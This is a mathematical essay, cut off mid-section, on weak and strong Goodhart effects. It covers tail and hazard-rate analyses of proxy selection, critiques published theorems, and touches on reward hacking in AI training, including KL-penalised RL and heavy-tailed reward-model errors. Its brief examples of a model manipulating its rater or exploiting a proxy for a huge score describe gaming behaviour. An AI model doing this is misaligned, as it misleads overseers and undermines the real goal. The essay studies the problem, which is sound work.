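# Weak and strong Goodhart effects: when optimising a proxy stops helping and when it does harm

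## Goals, proxies and what can happen when a proxy is pushed

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once people optimise for it. It concerns proxies, which are measures that stand in for something people want but cannot measure directly. For example, a university wants students who know a lot but cannot observe knowledge directly, so it sets an exam and admits students by score.

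Admitting the top half of applicants by exam score will almost certainly give a school students who know more on average than students chosen by lottery. Admitting only the top tenth will probably raise the average further. At some point, though, the highest scores start to depend a good deal on lucky guesses, coaching in exam technique or a leaked paper. If the cut-off rises beyond that point, the average knowledge of the admitted students may keep rising, level off, fall from its peak, or fall below what a lottery would have given.

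### Where the law comes from

The term "Goodhart effect" comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began setting targets for the money supply to control inflation, and each country tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with incomes and prices. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. This account comes from *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned first-person entry on a central-banking blog that appears to be by the British economist Charles Goodhart.

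Goodhart had studied the British case in a paper that he gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 and reprinted in 1984 as *Problems of Monetary Management*. In a bibliography of its conference volumes, the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) lists the paper as the first reference to the law. Goodhart claimed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". According to the blog entry, he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line, based on some limited observations but no deeper theory.

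Most people now quote Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second, a good class of British degree. The more everybody expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes between them.

Neither Goodhart nor Strathern specified whether the goal stalls or gets worse. Both described only the link between the measure and the goal, which can break whatever happens to the goal. For example, a central bank could lose the connection between money and inflation while inflation stayed level, fell or doubled. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, adds that the popular wording is too broad. Goodhart's regularity connected two different things, money and prices, but when the measure is the goal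 itself, there is no such connection to lose. A thermostat can therefore both measure and target temperature, and the number of smallpox cases remains a good measure for anyone trying to eliminate smallpox.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sort these failures into four categories by cause. They describe a metric used so heavily that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful", which leaves both outcomes possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) states more explicitly that the mechanisms behind the law do not imply that every proxy turns harmful, or that pushing a proxy harder always lowers the goal.

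### Goal, proxy, error and pressure

Write G for the goal, the quantity one really wants, and M for the proxy, the measurable quantity that somebody optimises in its place. The error ξ (the Greek letter xi) is whatever separates them, ξ = M − G, so that

M = G + ξ.

In the exam, G is knowledge, M is the score and ξ is everything else that moves the score. The formula requires G and M to be on the same scale, so exam marks must first be converted into units of knowledge. ξ includes the effects of coaching and cheating as well as any random noise.

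Optimisation pressure is how hard somebody pushes the proxy. The simplest form to analyse is selection, which means ranking all the candidates by M and keeping the fraction α with the highest values. A university that admits the top tenth of its applicants has α = 0.1, and it applies more pressure by making α smaller. As α shrinks, the expected proxy among the candidates kept rises by construction, but the expected goal, which is the quantity of interest, may not.

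Besides selection, developers can apply pressure by training an AI model against a scored reward, and each additional training step adds more. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes high scores as accompanying real quality early in training but diverging from it under strong optimisation. Developers can also increase pressure by weakening a penalty that keeps a system near its original behaviour. Similarly, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) treats tighter constraints on an agent as lower pressure.

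### Four curves

Suppose that knowledge is spread evenly from 0 to 100 across a very large group of applicants, so that a lottery would admit students who average 50. The exam has no top mark. Now take four versions of it, which differ only in the error:

- Luck follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of 20 marks.
- Luck follows an exponential distribution with an average of 20 marks. Every further 20 marks of luck cuts the number of students who have that much by the same factor, about 2.7.
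- Luck follows a power law. Everyone has at least 10 marks of it, and each doubling cuts the number of students who have that much by a factor of eight.
- Luck plays no part, but one applicant in 200 has seen the paper beforehand. These applicants all have a knowledge of 20, and they outscore everyone else.

Some of the luck averages more than zero, but this does not matter because adding a constant to every score leaves the ranking unchanged. The average knowledge of the admitted students, calculated from these distributions, is given below.

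| Share admitted | Normal luck | Exponential luck | Power-law luck | Leaked paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, or a lottery | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top 10% | 87 | 81 | 92 | 91 |
| Top 1% | 92 | 81 | 85 | 60 |
| Top 0.1% | 94 | 81 | 72 | 20 |
| Limit as the share shrinks to zero | 100 | 81 | 50 | 20 |

When luck is normally distributed, a stricter cut-off on the score always raises average knowledge, but slowly. Between the top 10% and the top 0.1%, the average score climbs from about 110 to about 150 while average knowledge gains only 7 marks, so the proxy increasingly overstates the goal.

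When luck is exponentially distributed, average knowledge stops rising at 81 once the university admits fewer than about one applicant in five. Raising the cut-off further neither increases nor reduces it. This setting, an evenly spread goal with an exponential error, comes from El-Mhamdi and Hoang's *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), which proves that the plateau is exact.

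When luck follows a power law, the average knowledge of admitted students peaks at 92, when roughly the top 8% are admitted, and falls with every stricter cut-off. It falls back towards 50 but never below it, because at extremely high cut-offs nearly everyone who passes does so through enormous luck, which is as likely for an ignorant student as for a good one. El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the same rise and fall.

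In the leaked paper example, strong selection gives a worse result than no selection. When the university admits the top 10% of applicants, cheats are a small minority of the intake, and the university would notice little wrong. At the top 1% they make up half the intake, and at the top 0.1% they make up all of it, with an average of 20 compared with 50 for a lottery. Here the error depends on the goal, since only weak students have large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much more extreme case, in which the expected goal falls without limit as α shrinks, even though the error averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal.

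In numerical work with a log-normal error (one whose logarithm is normal), El-Mhamdi and Hoang saw the goal rise, fall and then rise again past its first peak as the proxy was pushed, but they could not prove this pattern and doubt the computation's reliability. Authors also define "weak" and "strong" Goodhart effects differently, and *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds the label "benign".

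### The peak and the starting level

The starting level is the expected goal before anyone optimises the proxy, which is 50 in all four exams. The peak is the highest expected goal that any amount of pressure achieves. When the university with power-law luck admits the top 0.1%, its students average 72, which is 22 above the starting level but 20 below the peak. Selection this strict has gone too far, but it is still better than having no exam.

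The comparison with the peak helps in deciding how hard to push a proxy, and the comparison with the starting level helps in deciding whether to use it at all. If the university saw average knowledge falling as it raised the cut-off and responded by scrapping the exam, the average would drop from 72 to 50, when the university should have lowered the cut-off instead. In the leaked-paper exam at the same strictness, scrapping the exam would raise the average from 20 to 50, but going back to the top 10% would raise it far more.

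Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate this distinction with students who sit two tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains the students in general test-taking skill, the correlation probably weakens. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the overall result need not be worse than it would have been without the training, but that a more extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one. The result can therefore decline from its peak without falling below its starting level.

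Not every definition makes the point of comparison clear. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines reward hacking as optimisation that moves a model towards outputs with the highest proxy reward while "degrading" the true one, which could mean either kind of fall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* does set an explicit baseline, the "contemporary level" of performance, and mainly compares constrained agents that can exceed that level with highly capable ones that bring about catastrophe.

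### Light tails, heavy tails and the hazard rate

The first three exams differ only in how quickly large amounts of luck become rare. The tail of a distribution is the part that holds its extreme values, and it is usually described by the probability that a variable X is at least some large value x. A tail is light if this probability shrinks at least as fast as an exponential function of x, and heavy if it shrinks more slowly. Normal and exponential variables have light tails, with the exponential on the boundary, while power-law variables have heavy tails.

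The hazard rate puts a number on the shrinking at each point. It is the probability density at x divided by the probability of reaching x or more:

h(x) = f(x) / P(X ≥ x).

The hazard rate at x is the proportion, per unit of x, that go no further among the cases that reach x. The table compares a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an exponential variable with mean 1, and a power-law variable that has a minimum of 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The last column gives the average amount by which values above 10 exceed 10.

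| Variable | Chance of 5 or more | Chance of 10 or more | Hazard rate at 5 | Hazard rate at 10 | Average excess beyond 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00003% | about 8 in 10²⁴ | 5.2 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Exponential | 0.67% | 0.0045% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Power law | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 5 |

The normal variable's hazard rate rises, so values above 10 are almost impossible, and any that did occur would exceed 10 only slightly. The exponential variable's hazard rate is constant, so values above any positive threshold exceed it by one unit on average. The power-law variable's hazard rate falls, and the average amount by which values exceed a threshold grows in proportion to that threshold.

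The exponential and the power law look much alike up to 5. A thousand draws from each would contain about seven exponential values and about eight power-law values above 5, too small a difference to tell the two apart. But the power law is 22 times as likely to produce a value above 10. This makes the tail of a proxy's error hard to learn from ordinary, unselected cases, and strong selection on the proxy picks cases from that tail.

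In the exam, a student with one mark less knowledge needs one more mark of luck to reach the same cut-off. The hazard rate of luck is roughly the proportion by which this cuts the student's chance of getting in. If luck is exponentially distributed, the hazard rate is 5% per mark at every cut-off. If luck is normally distributed, it is about 16% for a student who needs 60 marks of luck and 26% for one who needs 100, so knowledge matters more as the cut-off rises. If luck follows a power law, it falls from 5% at 60 marks to 3% at 100 and 0.3% at 1,000, where knowledge has almost no effect on who gets in.

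## The view that the tail of the error decides: results for independent errors

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved theorems that formalise the comparison between the exams with different kinds of luck. To their knowledge, they were the first to link Goodhart's law mathematically to the tail of the gap between a proxy and its goal.

They imagine a large set of candidates, which could be research papers, strategic plans or settings of a neural network's weights, and draw one at random. Its proxy is M = G + ξ, and the error ξ is independent of G, so knowing how good a candidate really is gives no information about how far the proxy misjudges it. They measure the size of the error by a noise-to-signal ratio ε, where ε² = Var(ξ)/Var(G). The correlation between M and G across all candidates is then

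ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²).

A correlation of 0.9, for example, means that the error's standard deviation is 48% of the goal's.

They then keep the fraction α of candidates with the highest proxy, which amounts to setting a cut-off m, and ask how the correlation between M and G among those candidates changes as α shrinks towards zero. They call Goodhart's law weak when this correlation is close to zero and strong when it is negative. The correlation describes only whether a higher proxy still goes with a higher goal among candidates who have already passed. The expected goal of those candidates can keep rising while the correlation falls, so both need tracking.

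### Which candidates pass a high cut-off

Suppose first that the goal is bounded and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A candidate with goal g passes the cut-off m if its error ξ is at least m − g. Among the candidates that pass, the weight of each goal value g is therefore proportional to its original weight times P(ξ ≥ m − g), so selection changes the distribution of the goal only to the extent that this probability varies with g.

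If one candidate has a goal value of 0.4 and another has 0.9, the worse one always needs 0.5 more error to pass. As the cut-off rises, the errors they need move further out along the tail, so the better candidate's advantage depends on the hazard rate h there. If h is constant at c, the better candidate is e^(0.5c) times as likely to pass, however high the cut-off.

There are then three possibilities for a bounded goal as the cut-off rises without limit:

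- If the hazard rate settles at a positive constant, the relative weights of good and bad candidates stop changing and the expected goal stalls.
- If the hazard rate falls to zero, everyone becomes equally likely to pass and the expected goal returns to the starting level.
- If the hazard rate rises without limit, the best candidates crowd out all others and the expected goal approaches its maximum.

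The same reasoning gives the path as well as the end point. Differentiating the expected goal with respect to the cut-off gives

d/dm E[G | M ≥ m] = −Cov(G, h(m − G)),

where the covariance runs over the candidates who pass. The errors that matter at cut-off m lie between m − 1 and m. If the hazard rate rises across that stretch, better candidates face a lower hazard rate, the covariance is negative, and raising the cut-off increases the expected goal. If the hazard rate falls across it, raising the cut-off reduces the expected goal.

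The correlation that El-Mhamdi and Hoang track depends on a related quantity, the error's average excess beyond a threshold. A candidate with goal g who passes the cut-off m overshoots it, on average, by the error's average excess beyond m − g. If that excess grows with the threshold, worse candidates overshoot by more, and the correlation among those who pass is negative. A falling hazard rate always makes the average excess grow, but the growth can start while the hazard rate is still rising. When it does, there is a range of cut-offs at which the correlation is already negative, which is their strong case, but raising the cut-off still improves the expected goal.

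### Exponential and power-law errors

In their simplest case, G is uniform on [0, 1] and ξ is exponential with rate λ, so that its mean is 1/λ. The hazard rate is λ everywhere. Once the cut-off reaches 1, a candidate with goal g has weight e^(λg) at every cut-off, and the expected goal is

E[G | M ≥ m] = 1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

With an average error of 0.1, λ is 10 and the formula gives 0.90 for every m ≥ 1. Those who pass overshoot the cut-off by 0.1 on average, whatever their goal, so the correlation among them is exactly zero. This is their first theorem, and they call the result a weak Goodhart situation.

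The constants printed with this theorem are wrong because they set the scale of the error as though Var(G) were 1. A uniform variable on [0, 1] has variance 1/12, so the rate should be λ = √12/ε, not λ = 1/(ε√12). The plateau still exists, but at a different height. For example, an average error of 0.1 corresponds to ε ≈ 0.35 and a correlation of 0.94. The plateau for that proxy is at 0.90, whereas the printed formula gives 0.57, barely above the starting level of 0.5. For small errors, the plateau is at about 1 − ε/√12 and begins once α drops to about ε/√12.

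Their third and fourth theorems keep the uniform goal and give the error a power law with density proportional to x^(−β) above some minimum η, with β greater than 3 so that the variance is finite. The hazard rate is now (β − 1)/x, which falls towards zero. Take β = 4 and η = 0.1, which is the power-law exam of the previous section on a scale from 0 to 1. The chance of an error of at least x is (0.1/x)³, so for any cut-off from 1.1 upwards a candidate with goal g has weight (m − g)^(−3). Integrating gives a simple result:

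E[G | M ≥ m] = m/(2m − 1).

The table sets this beside the exponential error with mean 0.1.

| Cut-off m | Expected goal, exponential error | Share passing | Expected goal, power-law error | Share passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.90 | 3.7% | 0.92 | 5.0% |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 in 220,000 | 0.67 | 1 in 2,700 |
| 10 | 0.90 | about 8 in 10⁴¹ | 0.53 | 1 in 850,000 |
| No limit | 0.90 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

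At a cut-off of 1.1, the two proxies are about equally good, with the power-law one slightly better. At a cut-off of 2, even a perfect candidate needs an error of 1 to pass, which is ten times the average exponential error. Exponential errors that large are rare, and a candidate that needs 1.5 is still much less likely to pass than one that needs 1. With power-law errors, the candidate that needs 1 is only 3.4 times as likely to pass as the one that needs 1.5, and at a cut-off of 10 the best candidate is only 1.4 times as likely to pass as the worst.

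For the power law, the average excess beyond x is x/(β − 2). El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this to explain why the correlation becomes negative. Among candidates who pass, those with the lowest goals needed the largest errors, and candidates who needed larger errors overshoot the cut-off by more on average. They show that the correlation can get as low as −1/2 when β is near 4, the error is very small overall, and the cut-off is just above the score of a perfect candidate with the minimum error. As the cut-off rises further, the correlation stays negative but moves back towards zero, because the spread in M grows very large while the spread in G stays fixed.

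### The second rise with a log-normal error

They studied their fifth combination, a uniform goal with a log-normal error, only by computer. The expected goal seemed to rise a second time after falling, but the hazard-rate argument shows that this second rise cannot be real.

A log-normal variable's hazard rate rises to a single maximum and then falls towards zero. With the parameters used for ε = 1/4, the maximum occurs at an error of about 2.4. The expected goal must therefore rise until the cut-off m reaches 2.4. Once m passes 3.4, every error between m − 1 and m lies where the hazard rate is falling, so the expected goal must fall continuously towards its limit of 0.5.

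Between 2.4 and 3.4 the curve could in principle wobble, but a little calculus rules this out. Write E for the expected goal at cut-off m, and let a and b be the probabilities that the error reaches m − 1 and m, each divided by α. For a uniform goal, the slope of E is 1 − (1 − E)a − E·b. Wherever the slope is zero, the second derivative equals

(1 − E)a·h(m − 1) + E·b·h(m) − h̄,

where h̄ is the average hazard rate over the candidates who pass. At such a point (1 − E)a and E·b add up to 1, so the first two terms are a weighted average of the hazard rates at the two ends of the stretch. A zero slope also means that G and the hazard rate are uncorrelated among those who pass. When the hazard rate has a single hump, this is possible only if h̄ is higher than the hazard rate at both ends. The second derivative is therefore negative at every turning point, so every turning point is a peak. Two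 peaks would need a trough between them, so there is only one.

Rounding probably caused the second rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed the tail probability as ½ minus a number extremely close to ½. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns zero for that difference once the true answer is much below 10⁻¹⁶, which for ε = 1/4 happens at an error of about 7.5. As the cut-off passes that point, the worst candidates are the first to get a weight of exactly zero, because they need the largest errors. The computed average then rises sharply towards 1 while the true one keeps falling slowly. As a check, they replaced the uniform goal with 10,000 evenly spaced values and got similar curves, but this changes only how the computer adds up the weights and would not correct the weights themselves. Rounding would also explain their result at ε = 1/16, where the goal's rise slowed and then became rapid again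 without any fall in between. At that setting the hazard rate does not peak until the tail probability is around 10⁻⁵⁷, so the true curve should still be rising slowly when rounding starts to distort the computed one.

The log-normal case also shows that the limit can matter little in practice. For ε = 1/4, the expected goal peaks at about 0.85, is still about 0.81 when α is around 10⁻¹⁴, and does not fall to 0.6 until α is below 10⁻⁶⁰. The error is heavy-tailed, and the expected goal does eventually return to its starting level, but only under stricter selection than anyone could apply.

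### Goals without an upper limit

If the goal can take arbitrarily high values, extreme selection can work in a second way, because at any cut-off some candidates can pass on merit alone. Its effect then depends on how the tail of the error compares with the tail of the goal.

When the goal and the error are both normal, the expected goal at any given proxy value is a fixed fraction ρ² of the proxy's distance above average, so it rises without limit as the proxy does. With ρ = 0.9, the fraction is 81%. Candidates in the top 1% by proxy then have a goal 2.4 standard deviations above average, and those in the top one in a million have 4.5. Meanwhile, the correlation among the selected candidates falls from 0.9 to 0.54 in the top 1% and 0.36 in the top one in a million. It tends to zero, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's second theorem states, but only in proportion to 1/√(2 ln(1/α)). They call this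 a very weak Goodhart's law. They estimate that the correlation stays comfortably positive as long as α is above roughly exp(−1/(2ε²)), which for ρ = 0.99 is about one candidate in 50 billion. The falling correlation makes it harder to tell the selected candidates apart by their proxy, but the expected goal neither falls nor stalls.

In their fifth theorem, the goal follows a power law with exponent γ and the error follows one with exponent β. If the error has the lighter tail (γ < β), nearly everyone who passes an extreme cut-off m does so on merit, the correlation tends to 1 and the average goal grows without limit. If the error has the heavier tail, nearly everyone passes through error. The few who still pass on merit have a goal of about m. As the cut-off rises, their share shrinks in proportion to m^(β − γ), so they add an amount proportional to m^(1 + β − γ) to the average goal.

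This puts the dividing line at γ = β + 1. Suppose the error's exponent is 4 and the goal's is 4.5. The error has the heavier tail, but the expected goal still grows without limit, roughly as √m. The expected goal returns to the starting level only when the goal's exponent exceeds 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang state in their theorem that the correlation is negative whenever γ > β, unless γ = β + 2. But they verify the sign of the relevant constant only for γ > β + 1. When γ is between β and β + 1, the constant has the opposite sign, so the correlation stays positive. Their own approximations show the expected goal growing in that range.

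Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, reach the same dividing line from much more general assumptions. They ask for two things besides independence and a finite average goal. First, the error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is huge, this is almost always because one of them is huge. Log-normal and power-law errors both qualify. Second, the goal's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write this condition as

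t^p · P(G > t) / P(ξ > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

Under these conditions, the expected goal of candidates with M ≥ t tends to the starting level as t grows. For two power laws, the condition holds exactly when γ > β + 1.

The proof divides the candidates who pass the cut-off t into four groups by their goal, using a boundary that grows with t but much more slowly:

- Candidates with a very negative goal are rare to begin with, and they need an error even larger than t.
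- Candidates with an ordinary goal need an error close to t. The error's tail is so flat there that all of them have nearly the same chance of passing, and their goals keep the distribution they had before selection.
- Candidates with both a fairly large goal and a fairly large error are very rare, because with heavy tails one extreme value is far more likely than two moderate ones.
- Candidates whose goal alone nearly reaches t are rare too, but each of them adds about t to the total. The second condition needs its extra factor of t to cancel this.

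Only the second group survives in the limit, and its average goal is the starting level.

Thomas and Kwa also prove a converse. If the chance that the error reaches t + 1, divided by the chance that it reaches t, tends to zero as t grows, then the expected goal grows without limit for any independent goal with a finite average and no upper bound. Normal errors satisfy this condition, which corresponds to a hazard rate that rises without limit.

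The exponential error falls between the two theorems. With a standard normal goal and an exponential error with mean 0.5, the expected goal levels off at 2 standard deviations above average. If the goal had a heavier tail than the error, its expected value would grow without limit.

### How selective to be

A university or a company has to choose an actual cut-off, and for this the limits are less useful than the location of the peak. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that it can be counter-productive to select a smaller fraction than

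α ≈ ε = √(ρ⁻² − 1).

Under this rule, selection is safe down to the top 49% of candidates when the proxy's correlation is 0.9, and down to the top 14% when it is 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

Very few proxies have a correlation near 0.99 with what they stand for, so these figures would make almost every selection procedure look reckless. The rule comes from the case of a uniform goal with a power-law error. There, when the error is small, the expected goal starts to fall at around the point where the cut-off passes the highest possible goal, because beyond it every candidate needs an unusual amount of error to pass. For small ε, the share of candidates who pass at that point scales with ε. But the constant matters, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang have it wrong. Their fourth theorem gives the share who pass a cut-off of 1 + η as about ε√((β − 1)/(β − 3)),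 whereas their own appendix has the fraction under the root inverted, and the uniform goal's variance of 1/12 introduces a further factor of 1/√12.

The power-law exam has a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.3, so its scores have a correlation of 0.96 with knowledge. Under the rule, the university would stop at the top 30% of applicants, whose average knowledge is 84 out of 100. This is well below the peak of 92, which is reached at the top 8%. For the cut-off of 110 marks, the printed formula in the fourth theorem gives a share of 52%, while the corrected formula and direct calculation both give 5%.

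For other distributions the rule fails more completely. If the goal and the error are both normal, stricter selection never stops helping, whatever the correlation. If the error is exponential and the goal is bounded, stricter selection eventually stops helping but never hurts. In the power-law pair that El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot, with β = 3.5, γ = 7 and ε = 1/256, the goal starts to fall only when α is about 2⁻²², or one candidate in four million, whereas the rule would stop at one in 256. They point out this difference themselves. Even one in four million seems too early, because the formula they print for the minimum error in this pair is upside down and their plot appears to use it. With the correct formula, the fall begins at around one candidate in 10¹³. The rule's only input is the correlation, which does not by itself determine where the peak is.

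Thomas and Kwa instead base their advice on the tail of the error. In a companion post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, they conclude that one should not optimise too hard if the error is heavy-tailed, but can go "full speed ahead" if it is light-tailed. The advice for heavy tails is sound but gives no threshold for "too hard", and the log-normal example shows that this threshold may be far beyond anything achievable.

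For light tails the advice needs a qualification, because a tail can be light in the limit and still have a falling hazard rate over part of its range. If the hazard rate never falls, the expected goal never declines at any cut-off, whatever the distribution of the goal, as the formula for the slope shows. But suppose an exam has no luck in it except that a clerk adds 200 marks to one script in a hundred, chosen at random, and that knowledge is again spread evenly from 0 to 100. The error never exceeds 200, so its tail is as light as possible. With a cut-off of 90 marks, about 11% of applicants pass and their average knowledge is 91. With a cut-off anywhere from 100 to 200, only the clerk's mistakes pass, 1% of applicants, and their average is 50. With a cut-off of 290, one applicant in a thousand passes and the average is 95. The expected goal rises, falls and rises again because the hazard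 rate does. An optimiser who stopped at a cut-off between 100 and 200 would lose everything gained by selection, even though the error is bounded and independent of the goal. Thomas and Kwa add in a footnote that if the error's tail shrinks in large jumps, the expected goal may never settle at any limit.

Following tail-based advice also requires knowing what the tail looks like, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang list among their open problems. Estimating the tail takes a large sample of errors, which is often biased, and a measurement of the true goal for every case in it. They also suggest combining several proxies with independent errors, as schools do when they judge a student by several exams. Averaging n proxies reduces the typical error by a factor of √n, but the average has a tail as heavy as the heaviest among them, because one enormous error is enough to raise it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang point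 to robust statistics for better ways to combine proxies. The median of three exams, for instance, is badly wrong only if two of the three are. With the power-law luck used above, the median still has a power-law tail, so the average knowledge of those admitted would still eventually return to 50. But its hazard rate for large errors is about twice that of a single exam, whereas averaging the three leaves the rate roughly unchanged.

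### Why selection with independent error cannot do worse than a lottery

As in every case so far, the goal ends at or above its starting level for all independent errors, whatever their tails. A candidate with goal g passes the cut-off with probability P(ξ ≥ m − g), which never falls as g rises, because a better candidate can pass with a smaller error.

Now draw two candidates at random, with goals G and G′ and chances of passing s and s′. The better of the two has at least as good a chance of passing as the other, so the product (G − G′)(s − s′) is never negative. Its average over all pairs is twice E[G·s] − E[G]·E[s], so E[G·s] is at least E[G]·E[s]. The average chance of passing, E[s], is just α. Dividing both sides by α gives

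E[G | M ≥ m] ≥ E[G].

Thomas and Kwa prove the same thing by fixing the error first. Among candidates who all have the same error x, the cut-off keeps those with a goal of at least m − x, and their average goal cannot be lower than the average for all candidates. Averaging over all values of x preserves the inequality. The proof needs independence because candidates who share the same error must be a fair sample of all candidates, and they would not be if large errors occurred mainly among bad candidates.

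The result limits how bad a Goodhart effect of this kind can be. Thomas and Kwa call the return to the starting level "catastrophic", but they mean that selection loses everything it had gained, which leaves the selected candidates no worse than randomly chosen ones. Similarly, what El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart's law in their theorems on independent errors is a decline from the peak that never goes below the starting level. When they describe over-optimisation as harmful to the goal in those cases, they are comparing it with a more moderate cut-off.

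The proof needs only that better candidates are at least as likely to pass as worse ones, whatever the tail of the error. An error that depends on the goal can break this condition, as happens with the leaked paper and in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's construction with an unlimited loss.

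## What changes when the error depends on the goal

When the error is independent of the goal, a better candidate is at least as likely as a worse one to pass any cut-off. When the error depends on the goal, a candidate with goal value g passes the cut-off m with probability P(ξ ≥ m − g | G = g), and the tail of the error distribution can differ with g. A high cut-off then favours the candidates most prone to very large positive errors, which can be the best, the worst or any in between.

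### Is independence a reasonable assumption?

Readers of Thomas and Kwa's posts objected that the error is not independent of the goal. People usually worry about a proxy because it behaves differently in unfamiliar conditions. Smiles on human-looking faces are ordinarily a sign of happy people, but in a world with far more lifelike dummies than people, counting smiles would not measure happiness. Similarly, an expert can usually judge a research proposal well, but not if it contains superhumanly clever manipulation. In both examples the error is small in ordinary cases and huge in one particular kind of case, so it is very unlike random noise.

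Thomas and Kwa defend independence between the error and the goal as a toy model. Some properties of a plan raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise the rating without improving the plan. A property that causes an enormous error, such as a trick that gets the rater to type a very large number, probably does little else, so it should neither help nor harm the goal much.

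This works for tricks that good and bad candidates are equally likely to use, but not for the leaked exam paper, because students who know the subject have less reason to buy it.

Kwa (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, called the assumption that the error is independent of the goal the weakest part of the earlier work, and Kwa and colleagues write that it "seems to be violated in practice". They also have some indirect evidence against it. They sampled scores from open-source reward models, which grade a language model's answers, and found that the scores looked light-tailed. With light tails and independence, pushing the proxy harder should keep raising the goal, yet earlier experiments with small reward models had found that the goal eventually falls. They suspect that answers with very large errors have features that people dislike. But they allow that a better search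 might find heavy tails in the open models, or that the models in the earlier experiments might have had heavy-tailed errors.

A weaker assumption that still guaranteed good results would settle much of this dispute, but it isn't enough to assume that the error averages zero and has a light tail at every value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the goal is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Candidates whose goal value is within one standard deviation of the mean have a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other candidates have no error.

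If every candidate had the normal error, the expected goal would rise without limit, by about a fifth of a unit for each unit of the proxy. Removing the error from the very good and very bad candidates makes the proxy more accurate and improves moderate selection, raising the expected goal at a cut-off of 1 from 0.49 to 0.74. But at a cut-off of 3.5, the expected goal falls from 0.89 to 0.31, because without error a candidate with a goal of 2 can no longer pass, while a mediocre candidate still can if its error is large enough.

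Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal under extreme selection as 0, but it is 1. The error's hazard rate keeps rising, so the best of the error-prone candidates eventually make up almost all of those selected. The counterexample still works, because the expected goal would otherwise have grown without limit.

Kwa's 2024 post avoids the assumption by studying a different kind of pressure. Developers often train a model to score highly while penalising its KL divergence, a measure of how far its outputs have moved from the original model's. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high average score with almost no KL divergence by behaving as before nearly all the time and very rarely producing an output with a huge error. If the goal is light-tailed, the expected goal then stays close to its starting level, however the error depends on the goal, because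 such a small change in behaviour can't make extreme values of the goal common enough to shift its average much. If the goal is heavy-tailed, this result no longer holds, and Kwa notes that the expected goal could go to minus infinity.

### Thicker tails for worse candidates

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove in their sixth theorem that selection on a proxy can also lower the expected goal without limit. In their example the goal is never above 0, and its distance below 0 follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. The expected goal before selection is therefore −1, and very bad candidates are exponentially rare.

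Half the time, a candidate's error is a fixed negative amount. The other half, it follows a power law whose exponent depends on the goal:

β_g = 4 + 1/(1 − g).

The exponent is 5 for the best candidates (g = 0) and approaches 4 as candidates get worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang then adjust the fixed amount and the minimum of the power law so that the error has mean 0 and variance ε² at every value of the goal.

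Ordinary statistical checks would not reveal a problem with this proxy. The error is uncorrelated with the goal, and the proxy correlates with the goal as strongly as it would if the error were independent of the goal. With ε = 0.1, that correlation is 0.995. Typical errors are also nearly the same size for all candidates. The fixed negative error is about −0.097 for the best candidates and −0.093 for the worst, and positive errors start at about 0.073 and 0.062 respectively.

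In the far tail, each time the cut-off rises tenfold, the best candidates' chance of passing falls by a factor of 10,000, while a very bad candidate's chance falls by a factor of little more than 1,000. At a high enough cut-off, this slower fall outweighs the rarity of bad candidates. The table gives the expected goal for ε = 0.1, calculated from these distributions.

| Cut-off m | Share passing | Expected goal |
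|---|---|---|
| None | everyone | −1 |
| 0.06 | 2% | −0.03 |
| 1 | 1 in 170,000 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 1 in 130 million | −1.6 |
| 100 | 1 in 200 billion | −2.3 |

With an independent power-law error, the last column would rise to a peak and fall back towards −1. Here it falls past −1 once fewer than roughly one candidate in four million passes, and it never stops falling, though it falls extremely slowly. The proof guarantees only a drop of order ε√(ln m). The true drop is closer to √(ln m), but an expected goal of −10 would still need a cut-off above 10⁴⁰. The theorem therefore shows that harm can be unlimited even with a good correlation, a zero-mean error and a constant variance. It gives no reason to expect much harm from any selection that people could carry out with this particular proxy.

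For the loss to be unlimited, the goal must also have no worst possible value.

The same construction can be reversed. If the best candidates had an exponent of 4 and the worst had one close to 5, extreme selection would raise the expected goal to 0, its best possible value, even though the error would be just as heavy-tailed as before.

### When goal and error are jointly normal

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two cases of dependence in full. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal with mean zero. Write a for the variance of the goal, b for the variance of the error and c for their covariance. As the cut-off rises,

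E[G | M > m] ≈ (a + c)·m / (a + b + 2c).

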